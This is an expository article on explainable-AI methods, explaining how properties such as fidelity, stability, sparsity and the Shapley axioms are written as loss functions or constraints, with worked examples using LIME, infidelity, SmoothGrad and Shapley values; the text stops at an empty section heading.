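# Desirable properties of explanation methods and how loss functions enforce them

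## How an expectation about explanations becomes a number

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. In a deep neural network, the output depends on millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell why the model made a decision by reading them. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, often together with one input, and returns a simpler account of what the model does. Research on these methods is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning.

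Explanations are harder to check than predictions. A bank can compare predicted defaults with the defaults that later happened, but no data set of real loans records the correct explanation, as the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out. Researchers therefore rely on properties that a good explanation should have, such as matching the model or staying much the same when the input barely changes. To compute with such an expectation, they have to write it as a formula. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one. They merged the measures into 41 groups, 18 of which directly concern whether the explanation matches the model.

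### Models, attributions and surrogates

Let f be the model and x = (x₁, …, x_K) an input with K features. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of the formulas in use, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write E(f, x) for the explanation of f at x. The explanation is often an attribution, which is a list of K numbers that each give one feature's contribution to the output. It can also be a surrogate, which is a simple model g, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, that imitates f everywhere or only near x. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear surrogate around one input.

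What a tester can measure depends on whether the explanation is a surrogate or a list of attributions. A surrogate makes predictions, so a tester can compute the difference f(x′) − g(x′) at any input x′. A list of attributions makes no predictions, so the tester has to change the input, for example by removing the features with the largest attributions, and measure how far the output moves. Most models cannot take an input with missing features, so the tester must replace each removed feature with some value, called the baseline. Subhash and colleagues stress that the choice of baseline has a large effect on the resulting score.

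An attribution can also double as a surrogate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave each feature a switch z′ᵢ, equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and wrote

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions, φ₀ is a base value, and M is the number of switches. Shapley values, from game theory, are one choice of these coefficients.

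A function of two features is enough to show where attribution gets difficult. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, explained at the input (1, 1), with 0 standing for "absent". It has four values:

| | x₂ absent (0) | x₂ present (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ absent (0)** | 0 | 0 |
| **x₁ present (1)** | 0 | 1 |

Switching on x₁ adds 1 to the output if x₂ is already on and nothing if x₂ is off. The contribution of x₁ therefore depends on x₂, but its attribution has to be a single number, and different methods give different numbers.

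### Finished models and models that explain themselves

Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model f that has already been trained and do not change it. The alternative is to build a model whose own workings serve as the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, in which each feature has a fixed coefficient, and let a neural network choose the coefficients for each input. The prediction becomes f(x) = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ, where the h's are a small number of concepts (raw features or learned ones) and the θ's are their coefficients. A user reads the coefficients as the explanation, and the model uses the same coefficients to compute its prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that if the coefficients can vary freely between inputs, the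 model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they also require the coefficients to change slowly as the input changes.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that building interpretability into a model restricts the choice of model and may reduce accuracy, while post-hoc methods offer no recourse when they explain an arbitrary model poorly. As a compromise, they propose training an ordinary model so that a post-hoc method will later explain it well.

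### Loss functions and penalty weights

Both of those projects depend on a loss function, a formula that returns a smaller number for better results. An optimiser is a program that adjusts a set of values to make that number as small as it can. In ordinary training, the loss is the model's prediction error, and the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. For explanations, the loss can be the gap between the surrogate and the model, and the optimiser can adjust the surrogate's coefficients.

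With more than one wish there is more than one loss, and the usual remedy is to add them up. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, write the general problem as

E* = argmin over E of Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ(E; f),

that is, find the explanation E for which the weighted sum of losses is smallest. Each Lᵢ is a loss term for one property, and its penalty weight λᵢ sets how much that property counts against the others.

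Suppose one surrogate has an error of 0.10 and uses eight features, while another has an error of 0.25 and uses two. The loss is the error plus λ times the number of features. At λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.18 and 0.27, so the optimiser selects the longer explanation. At λ = 0.05 they are 0.50 and 0.35, so it selects the shorter one. The switch happens at λ = 0.025. The right λ can't be calculated from the data, because error and length have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much extra error to accept for each feature removed. That decision depends on what the explanation is for. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with explanations that matched the model closely, but reasoned better about "what if" questions with explanations that stayed stable across inputs.

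Minimizing a single loss term on its own tends to produce a useless explanation. For example, an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, and an empty one is perfectly short. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes a model that learns masks to select features, using several loss terms, one of which rewards sparse masks. When the researchers dropped the term that keeps the masks different from one another, the model trained on a phishing-website data set learned masks of all zeros, which gave every feature of every website zero importance. Tadesse and colleagues note that fidelity, stability, low complexity and smoothness (similar attributions for similar features) cannot all reach their best values at once unless f is linear, so raising the weight on every term does not solve the problem.

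### Four ways to impose a property

A property can enter a method through a weighted sum, but the strictest way is a constraint that must hold exactly. Lundberg and Lee require the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output, so for the product function at (1, 1), φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ must equal exactly 1. A penalty can also act as a constraint if its weight is infinite. In one version of their method, a regression enforces the exact sum by putting infinite weight on two cases, all features present and all features absent.

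A softer approach is to make the property a term in the loss that the explainer minimises. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures g's error in approximating f, π gives more weight to points near the input, and Ω penalises complexity. The optimiser trades accuracy against simplicity without changing f.

A penalty in the model's training loss has a wider effect because it can change f itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train their networks on L_y + λL_θ. The first term is the ordinary classification error. The second penalizes the difference between the true slope of f at x and the slope f would have if the coefficients θ were constants. The two slopes agree when the model behaves like a linear one near x. The weight λ sets the trade-off between predictive performance and stable coefficients. Explanations can therefore improve because the model has become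 easier to explain, even though the explanation method stays the same.

Last, a property can serve as a score that is computed afterwards and influences nothing. Plumb and colleagues run LIME on test data and report the average squared gap between surrogate and model in a small neighbourhood of each input. Their training penalty uses the same idea, so the score may not be an independent test. However, the penalty relies on a quick linear fit instead of the real explainer, and on a wider neighbourhood (a standard deviation of 0.5, against 0.1 for the score). Dembinsky and colleagues relate the general problem to Goodhart's law, by which a measure may no longer be a reliable check on a method once the method optimises it. Even a score that no method has optimised is only indirect evidence. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists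 the usual properties and warns that meeting them does not always make an explanation useful or correct.

### Methods that optimise nothing

Many popular methods involve no training and no search. The plain gradient method computes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output would change if that feature moved slightly, and uses these derivatives as the attribution. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Tadesse and colleagues call such methods forward computations. They favour a property only through their design. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients because averaging should make the explanation more stable.

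Such a method may still return the explanation that minimises some loss. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) identifies this loss for eight methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients. For SmoothGrad, it is the average squared distance between the coefficients w of a linear surrogate and the gradients of f at noisy copies of x. The mean of a set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so the best w is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad returns. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the gradient at x.

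This result shows what gradients approximate, but it gives the user no penalty weight to adjust. The closest equivalent in SmoothGrad is the width of the noise, and Tadesse and colleagues found that changing it could shift fidelity and stability in unintuitive ways. Han and colleagues list guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT among the methods that do not fit the scheme.

### The properties and their names

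To organize the formulas, Subhash and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, followed the citations, and searched for the key terms they had collected. Almost every property written as a formula fell into one of four groups. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes. Fidelity is how well the explanation captures the model's actual decision process. Compactness is how little effort the explanation takes to understand, which in practice is measured by some count of its size. Homogeneity is whether another property, usually fidelity, is equally good for different groups of inputs, such as men and women in a medical data set.

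The table gives local accuracy, missingness and consistency a row each, although the survey groups all three under fidelity.

| Property | Expectation | Common formula | Rival names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation matches the model | Average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x | Faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness |
| Local accuracy | The parts add up to the output | f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, over the features present | Completeness, summation-to-delta |
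| Missingness | An absent feature gets no credit | If x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0 | A case of "no false positives" |
| Consistency | A feature that contributes at least as much in every context gets no less credit | If switching on i adds at least as much in f′ as in f, whatever else is present, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x) | Monotonic consistency |
| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Largest ‖E(f, x′) − E(f, x)‖ for x′ within distance r of x | Robustness, continuity, low sensitivity |
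| Reproducibility | Retraining the model or rerunning the explainer changes little | Distance between the old and the new explanation of the same x | Consistency, stability, identity |
| Sparsity | The explanation is short | Number of non-zero φᵢ, or the sum of their absolute sizes | Compactness, parsimony, low complexity |
| Plausibility | The explanation looks right to a person | Overlap between the top features and those a person marked | Coherence, comprehensibility |

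Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility, the last row of the table, among their seven desirable properties. But Subhash and colleagues do not consider it a property of explanations, because they think a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly should look implausible.

Several of the rival names are also ambiguous, which is a bigger problem than having more than one name for the same property. "Completeness" can mean that the attributions add up exactly, or that a set of concepts preserves most of the model's accuracy. Subhash and colleagues also found that the literature had treated the L_θ penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola as a measure of complexity, though it measures how sharply the coefficients change with the input.

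"Consistency" is even more ambiguous. Lundberg and Lee use it for the rule in the table. In the textbook chapter, it means that two models trained on the same task, with similar predictions, receive similar explanations. For Dembinsky and colleagues, it means that the explainer returns the same result each time it runs on the same input. "Stability" has shifted toward this last meaning too. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) computes it as the average correlation between ten runs of one explainer on one input. The security model with the vanishing masks scores 1.0 on this kind of measure simply because its procedure contains no randomness. The score doesn't measure how the explanation changes at a neighbouring input.

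People can agree on what a property means and still measure it with different formulas. If an attribution jumps by 0.1 between two inputs only 0.001 apart, the formula in the table gives 0.1, which may look harmless. A common alternative divides that change by the distance between the inputs, which gives 100.

Such choices affect results. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, ranked explainer settings by several measures, all called faithfulness, and checked whether the rankings agreed. One measure correlated moderately with others, at around 0.5 to 0.65, and two showed no correlation with the rest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three decisions, usually unstated, that every such measure involves: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons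 count as evidence for that claim, and how to combine those comparisons into one number.

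## Fidelity: matching the model's outputs

Most fidelity losses measure the difference between what the explanation predicts for a changed input and what the model returns for it. The researcher chooses which changes to make and how much weight to give each error, and these choices can greatly alter the explanation.

### LIME, term by term

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME describes the input with on/off switches that a person can follow, such as whether a word appears in a text or whether a patch of an image is visible. It turns off random sets of switches, records the model's output f(z) for each altered input z, and looks for the surrogate g that minimises

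Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the samples, and z′ is the list of switches that produced z.

The squared difference is the fidelity loss. Because of the square, one large miss costs more than several small ones.

The kernel π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) sets the weight of each sample z. D is the distance between z and the explained input, and σ is a width the user chooses. A sample at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of the explained input itself, and a sample at distance 2σ gets less than 2%.

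In LIME's standard form, the complexity penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so g cannot use more than K features, however much accuracy they would add. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is intractable, so LIME picks K features with the Lasso, a regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those K features by least squares.

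To test the method, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, so that each model used at most ten features for any input. With K set to 10, LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. The test shows that LIME can find the features a simple model uses, but not whether it estimates the sizes of their coefficients correctly. The switches also can't express some kinds of behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned images "retro", no list of visible patches can explain why.

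### A good average fit can miss the explained input

The product function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ has only four possible on/off inputs, so we can work out the fit by hand. With equal weight on all four and no limit on the number of features, the best linear surrogate is g = −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2.

| Input | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
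| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |

The mean squared error is 1/16. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. Here R² is 2/3, which suggests a reasonable fit, but at (1, 1), the input to be explained, the surrogate predicts 3/4 and the model returns 1.

The kernel narrows this gap but doesn't close it. With Euclidean distance and σ = 1, the slopes rise to 0.73 and the prediction at (1, 1) rises to 0.93. The surrogate becomes less accurate far away, predicting −0.53 at (0, 0), where the model returns 0. Limiting the number of features widens the gap at (1, 1). With K = 1 and equal weights, the best surrogate is x₁/2 (or, equally good, x₂/2). It has a mean squared error of 1/8, predicts 1/2 at (1, 1), and assigns zero weight to one of two equally important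 features.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured the same effect on a network trained to classify points in a plane into two interlocking half-moons. Burger picked 50 points where the network's predicted probability was almost exactly one half, fitted a logistic surrogate around each, and tested the surrogates on fresh samples. The mean squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within 0.3 of the explained point. Only about 4% of the samples fall that close, so their errors have little effect on the overall average. All 50 points lay on the boundary between the classes, where the output may change quickly, so the difference could be smaller elsewhere.

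A fidelity score also doesn't determine the coefficients. In a second experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in a census data set and varied LIME's sampling method. The coefficients changed, but the error on held-out samples did not change to a similar degree, so two users could get different explanations of the same prediction with nearly the same fidelity score.

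### Matching slopes instead of outputs

Gradient matching, the loss that SmoothGrad minimises, is the average of

‖∇f(z) − w‖²

over inputs z near x, where ∇f(z) lists the slopes of the model at z and w those of a linear surrogate. The best w is again the average gradient. For the product function the gradient at (x₁, x₂) is (x₂, x₁), so matching in a tiny neighbourhood of (1, 1) gives slopes of (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the average is (1/2, 1/2). The loss is the same in both cases, and only the set of inputs has changed.

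Han and colleagues prove that if the gradient-matching loss is zero, f and g differ by at most a constant, which the loss does not determine. They suggest setting the constant to f(0), which works when f is linear. For the product function with slopes (1, 1), that choice makes g equal 2 at the explained input, where f equals 1. Setting the constant to −1 instead gives g = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is exact at three of the four inputs and wrong by 1 at (0, 0).

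The missing constant matters to anyone who wants to recover the prediction from the explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, require that inputs with the same explanation receive the same predicted label. They call this property consistency, a term that also has other meanings. A bare gradient can fail this test because two inputs can have the same gradient but different outputs, and LIME can also fail it.

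### Infidelity: predicting the change in output

A list of attributions without a constant cannot predict an output, but it can predict a change in output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) built a loss on this idea in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let I be the amount subtracted from the input, so that the model receives x − I. The attribution φ predicts that the output will fall by I·φ, which is each feature's change times its attribution, added up. The output actually falls by f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

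INFD(φ) = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The average runs over a distribution of perturbations I that the researcher chooses.

In the product example at (1, 1), removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A perfect attribution would need φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, which is impossible. If the three removals are equally likely, infidelity is lowest at (2/3, 2/3), where it equals 1/9.

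The general solution takes one step of calculus. The loss is quadratic in φ, so setting its derivative to zero gives a set of linear equations, and solving them gives

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This optimum is a least-squares regression of the drops in output on the perturbations, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes. The matrix E[I Iᵀ] measures how strongly the features change together, and its inverse separates their effects. Yeh and colleagues write the same optimum with Integrated Gradients in place of the drops in output, which makes it a kind of smoothed Integrated Gradients.

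Both factors in the formula depend on the perturbations, so a different distribution produces a different "most faithful" attribution of the same prediction:

| Perturbations at (1, 1) | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny changes to one feature at a time | (1, 1), the gradient |
| Removing one feature at a time | (1, 1) |
| Removing x₁, x₂ or both, equally often | (2/3, 2/3) |
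| Always removing both | Any pair that adds up to 1 |

The matrix in the last row has no inverse because a single perturbation cannot separate the effects of two features. The attributions (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) therefore both have zero loss. Weighting the removals differently yields Shapley values, which the next section covers.

Recent papers report infidelity under very different perturbations. *FRInGe* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to images. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches with random values and rescales each attribution before scoring it. In the product example, the attribution (1, 1) has an infidelity of about 0.00000016 under the small noise. Removing both features lowers the output by 1, but the attribution predicts a fall of 2, so its infidelity is 1. *Pulling Back the Curtain* acknowledges that any choice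 of perturbations biases the evaluation, and it limits its claims to the protocol it used.

### What minimising infidelity achieved

Yeh and colleagues computed the optimal attribution for images by removing random squares, and compared it with existing methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). KernelSHAP is a method that estimates Shapley values, and they had no usable result for it on ImageNet. Lower infidelity is better:

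| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimum for square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The optimum has the lowest score in the table because it is defined to minimise that score. With the perturbations that define Shapley values, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity, as the theory also predicts.

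Evidence from outside the score is more useful. Yeh and colleagues scrambled the final layer of an image classifier and measured how much each explanation changed. An explanation that depends on the model should change a lot, so its correlation with the original should be low. When they compared the absolute values of the attributions, the correlation was 0.28 for the optimum and 0.57 to 0.62 for four other methods. When they kept the signs, the optimum had no clear advantage (0.13, against 0.10 to 0.18).

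They also ran a test with people. Each input showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. Two models each classified these inputs with over 95% accuracy, but one relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at explanations and guessed which half the model used. They were right 88% of the time with the infidelity optimum, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with plain gradients, compared with 50% for random guessing. The result supports the measure, but the design favoured it, because the perturbations for the optimal explanation removed exactly the left or the right half, the two possible answers. An analyst who doesn't already know the candidate answers could not choose perturbations so well.

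### Forcing the surrogate through the explained input

Infidelity measures every change from f(x), so the attribution acts as a surrogate that matches the model exactly at the explained input. LIME does not require this match. Requiring it in the equally weighted fit of the product function changes the intercept to −1/3 and the slopes to 2/3, the same slopes that minimised infidelity when the three removals were equally likely. The surrogate now predicts exactly 1 at (1, 1), but its mean squared error over the four inputs, the usual fidelity score, rises from 1/16 to 1/12.

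Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) studied this conflict for probabilistic linear explanations. They code each feature as −1 or +1, allow at most k non-zero coefficients in w, and require w·x = f(x) exactly, a constraint they call anchoring. They compare two errors. The fidelity error is the average squared gap between surrogate and model over a neighbourhood of x. The relevance error measures how far the model's outputs differ from f(x) on only those inputs z for which the surrogate gives the same output as for x (w·z = w·x).

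Suppose a model approves a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant has an income above a threshold and a low debt ratio. If the model refuses 2% of the other applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. If it refused 40% of them, the two conditions would be a poor reason for the approval, even if the surrogate fitted the model well on average.

Minimising the relevance error directly is computationally out of reach for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error and rely on anchoring to connect the two. Among the inputs with w·z = w·x, an anchored surrogate always predicts f(x), so its error there is exactly the difference between f(x) and f(z). These inputs also make up a guaranteed minimum share of the neighbourhood. Together the two facts give the bound

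relevance error ≤ (1 + e⁻ˢ)ᵏ × fidelity error,

where a larger s means samples closer to x. With k = 5 and s = 1 the factor is 4.79. Without anchoring, the argument fails at its first step.

For the experiment they trained neural networks on 16 data sets and explained ten predictions from each, giving every explainer the same 5,000 samples and letting LIME use five coefficients. LIME's surrogate missed the model's output at the explained input in all 160 cases. The average miss per data set ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, on a scale from −1 to +1. The table compares LIME with the anchored surrogate on three of the data sets:

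| Data set | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error, and its advantage was larger when its output at the explained input was further from the model's (a correlation of 0.92). Its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other, and at the median it was 1.3 times as large.

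The anchored method was built to control relevance, and the results varied widely between the ten inputs of a data set, so the size of the difference on any one data set is uncertain, though its direction is hard to dismiss. On the four data sets where the sample size was varied, more data did not help LIME, and anchored surrogates fitted to 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000.

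### Training a network whose weights predict nearby outputs

Matching the model's output at the explained input is not enough by itself, as a family of self-explaining networks shows. A mesomorphic network, like the networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, generates new coefficients for each input. Its prediction is the linear formula w₀ + Σwⱼxⱼ, so its weights always reproduce the prediction exactly.

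Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* how badly such weights can mislead. Suppose the true relation is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the input (2, 4), the correct output is 14. The weights (1, 3) and (7, 0) both give this output, so ordinary training rewards them equally, even though (7, 0) implies that x₂ has no effect.

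The original design also penalises the sum of the absolute weights to encourage short explanations, which can make the problem worse. At (2, 4), the weights (0, 3.5) also produce 14, and their absolute values sum to 3.5, compared with 4 for the true weights. The solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on whichever feature has the largest value, or on the intercept if every feature is smaller than 1.

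One remedy would be to penalise the gap between the weights and the network's own gradient, which is gradient matching applied during training. Hammer and colleagues reject it because gradients of deep networks can be noisy and because the optimiser would have to differentiate a derivative. Their alternative, local fidelity regularisation, creates K artificial points x̃ₖ between the training input x and its neighbours, and adds the penalty

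(1/K) Σₖ (f(x̃ₖ) − w₀(x) − Σⱼ wⱼ(x) x̃ₖⱼ)².

The weights computed at x must now also predict the network's outputs at nearby points. In the example, the weights (7, 0) would fail as soon as x₂ changed.

They first trained networks on data from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, and inspected the weights at one test input where both features were small:

| | True value | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
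|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Slope for x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Slope for x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without the penalty, the network predicted almost as accurately as the noise allowed, so a user who checked only the accuracy would not have noticed that the network's weights implied neither feature mattered.

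On a benchmark with a step-like target function, Hammer and colleagues scored explanations by infidelity, rescaled for the size of the perturbations, where lower is better. The regularised network scored 0.13, the unregularised one 3.95, and LIME 3.20. LIME was applied to a different, conventional network, so part of its difference from the regularised network may arise because the regularised network is easier to explain. LIME did better on a separate score of whether the features are in the right order, with 0.79 against 0.72 for the regularised network, where higher is better.

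With the penalty, the average AUROC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) across seven real data sets rose from 0.808 to 0.818. AUROC fell on two of them, most clearly on a data set with 1,636 features and 414 examples, where the tuning procedure selected a penalty weight that was too large.

### Same outputs, different computation

Some papers claim that fidelity shows more than agreement between outputs. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another local surrogate, states that capturing the model's behaviour close to the input ensures that the explanation represents the model's decision-making process. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* makes the weaker claim that high fidelity indicates a trustworthy description of the model's local behaviour.

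A counterexample to the stronger claim needs only two features. One program multiplies x₁ by x₂. Another computes

((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4,

which squares the sum and the difference and never multiplies one feature by the other. The two programs return the same output for every input and have the same slopes everywhere. Any explanation therefore gets the same score for both, whether the loss is LIME's, gradient matching or infidelity. More samples or a better kernel cannot help, because the losses never use the intermediate steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes the restriction explicit for infidelity, which uses the model only through its outputs at the original and the perturbed input.

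Real models more often agree on familiar inputs and differ elsewhere, so a well-chosen perturbation can distinguish them. A program that returns x₂ if x₁ is above one half, and 0 otherwise, matches the product x₁x₂ on all four on/off inputs, so LIME fits the same surrogate to both. But at the input (1, 1), the gradient of the product is (1, 1), while the gradient of the program is (0, 1). Likewise, the two bird-and-frog models would usually agree when the picture matches the caption, and removing either the picture or the caption reveals which one each model needs. Such tests can show which inputs a model depends on, but not which steps it takes to combine them.

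Whether an explanation needs to reflect the model's internal computation as well as match its outputs depends on the user. A loan applicant who wants to know which change would reverse a refusal needs to know only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, and a surrogate with high fidelity around the applicant's input can show this. An engineer who wants to find and repair the faulty part of a network needs to know how the network computes its answer, which requires measuring or altering its internal parts.

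## Local accuracy, missingness and consistency in Shapley-value explanations

A fidelity loss allows some error everywhere, and LIME's surrogate usually doesn't exactly match even the prediction it is meant to explain. Lundberg and Lee instead listed three properties that an attribution must satisfy exactly, and argued that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a group's joint earnings among its members.

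### The three properties

Let the value function (or characteristic function) v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. In practice, v(S) is usually an average over baseline values.

**Local accuracy** requires

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ,

where x′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present in the explained input and 0 if it is absent. The expectation is that of an itemised bill. If a model predicts a 30% risk of default for one applicant and 10% with no features known, the attributions have to account for all 20 points.

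**Missingness** requires φᵢ = 0 whenever x′ᵢ = 0. For example, a feature whose measurement failed should get no credit for the prediction. Local accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because the sum multiplies φᵢ by x′ᵢ, so φᵢ could be any number when x′ᵢ = 0.

**Consistency** compares two models, f and f′, with value functions v and v′. If

v′(S) − v′(S without i) ≥ v(S) − v(S without i)

for every set S, then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x). People expect that a feature will not lose credit when a model comes to rely on it more.

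Popular methods for decision trees violate this expectation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, showed with two small trees that predict a score from fever and cough. These methods follow the path from the top of the tree to the prediction and credit each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Suppose tree A splits on fever first and tree B on cough first, with a quarter of the data in each leaf:

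| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither symptom | 0 | 0 |
| Output with fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Output with cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Output with both | 80 | 90 |
| Credit to cough, path method | 40 | 25 |
| Credit to cough, Shapley value | 30 | 35 |

Tree B gives the same output as tree A, plus 10 points when cough is present, so cough matters more in B. In A, the average output rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so the path method gives cough a credit of 40. In B, the cough split is higher in the tree and raises the average only from 25 to 50, so cough's credit falls to 25.

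### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value of feature i among M present features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, add the features one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and take the average.

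For the product function at (1, 1), the two features can be added in two orders. In each order, the first feature contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature's average contribution is 1/2. The base value is 0, and adding the two contributions gives 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the model's output.

Removing one feature at a time from the full input instead gives each of the two features an attribution of 1, so the attributions sum to twice the output. This method is consistent and can satisfy missingness by giving absent features zero, but it fails local accuracy because it counts the joint effect of the two features twice.

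### Why uniqueness needs a fourth property

The uniqueness theorem goes back to Peyton Young, who proved in 1985 that the Shapley values are the only way to divide a group's earnings that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, which corresponds to local accuracy. If a member contributes at least as much to every subgroup in one game as in another, their share in the first game must be at least as large as in the second, which corresponds to consistency. Two members who contribute equally to every subgroup must get equal shares, a condition called symmetry.

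Lundberg and Lee added missingness to adapt Young's result to models, and left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that consistency does not imply symmetry.

The counterexample is an attribution that uses one fixed order instead of averaging over all of them. It removes the present features in that order and credits each with the drop in output when it leaves. For the product function, removing x₁ first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing x₂ then changes nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). This method passes all three tests:

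- The drops add up to the whole difference between the full input and the empty one, so local accuracy holds.
- Absent features get zero by definition.
- Each feature's credit is one of the differences v(S) − v(S without i). If all of these are at least as large in another model, so is this one, and consistency holds.

Yet x₁ gets all the credit even though x₁ and x₂ play identical roles in the product. The opposite order gives (0, 1), and a fixed 70:30 mixture of the two orders gives (0.7, 0.3), which also satisfies the three properties. These properties therefore allow infinitely many attributions, and symmetry selects (1/2, 1/2).

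Symmetry also needs careful wording, because it can conflict with missingness. Suppose either of two features alone gives an output of 1 and both together give 2, but only the first is present in the explained input. Missingness requires the second feature to get an attribution of zero. If symmetry applied to absent features, the first would also get zero, and the attributions could not add up to the output of 1. Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, and proves that the Shapley values are the only attribution that satisfies the corrected set of four properties. The thesis also corrects the originally printed formula, because that version can violate local accuracy when some features are absent. These corrections leave the standard Shapley values unchanged, but anyone who justifies the values by their uniqueness now has to defend symmetry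 as well.

### From rules to a loss

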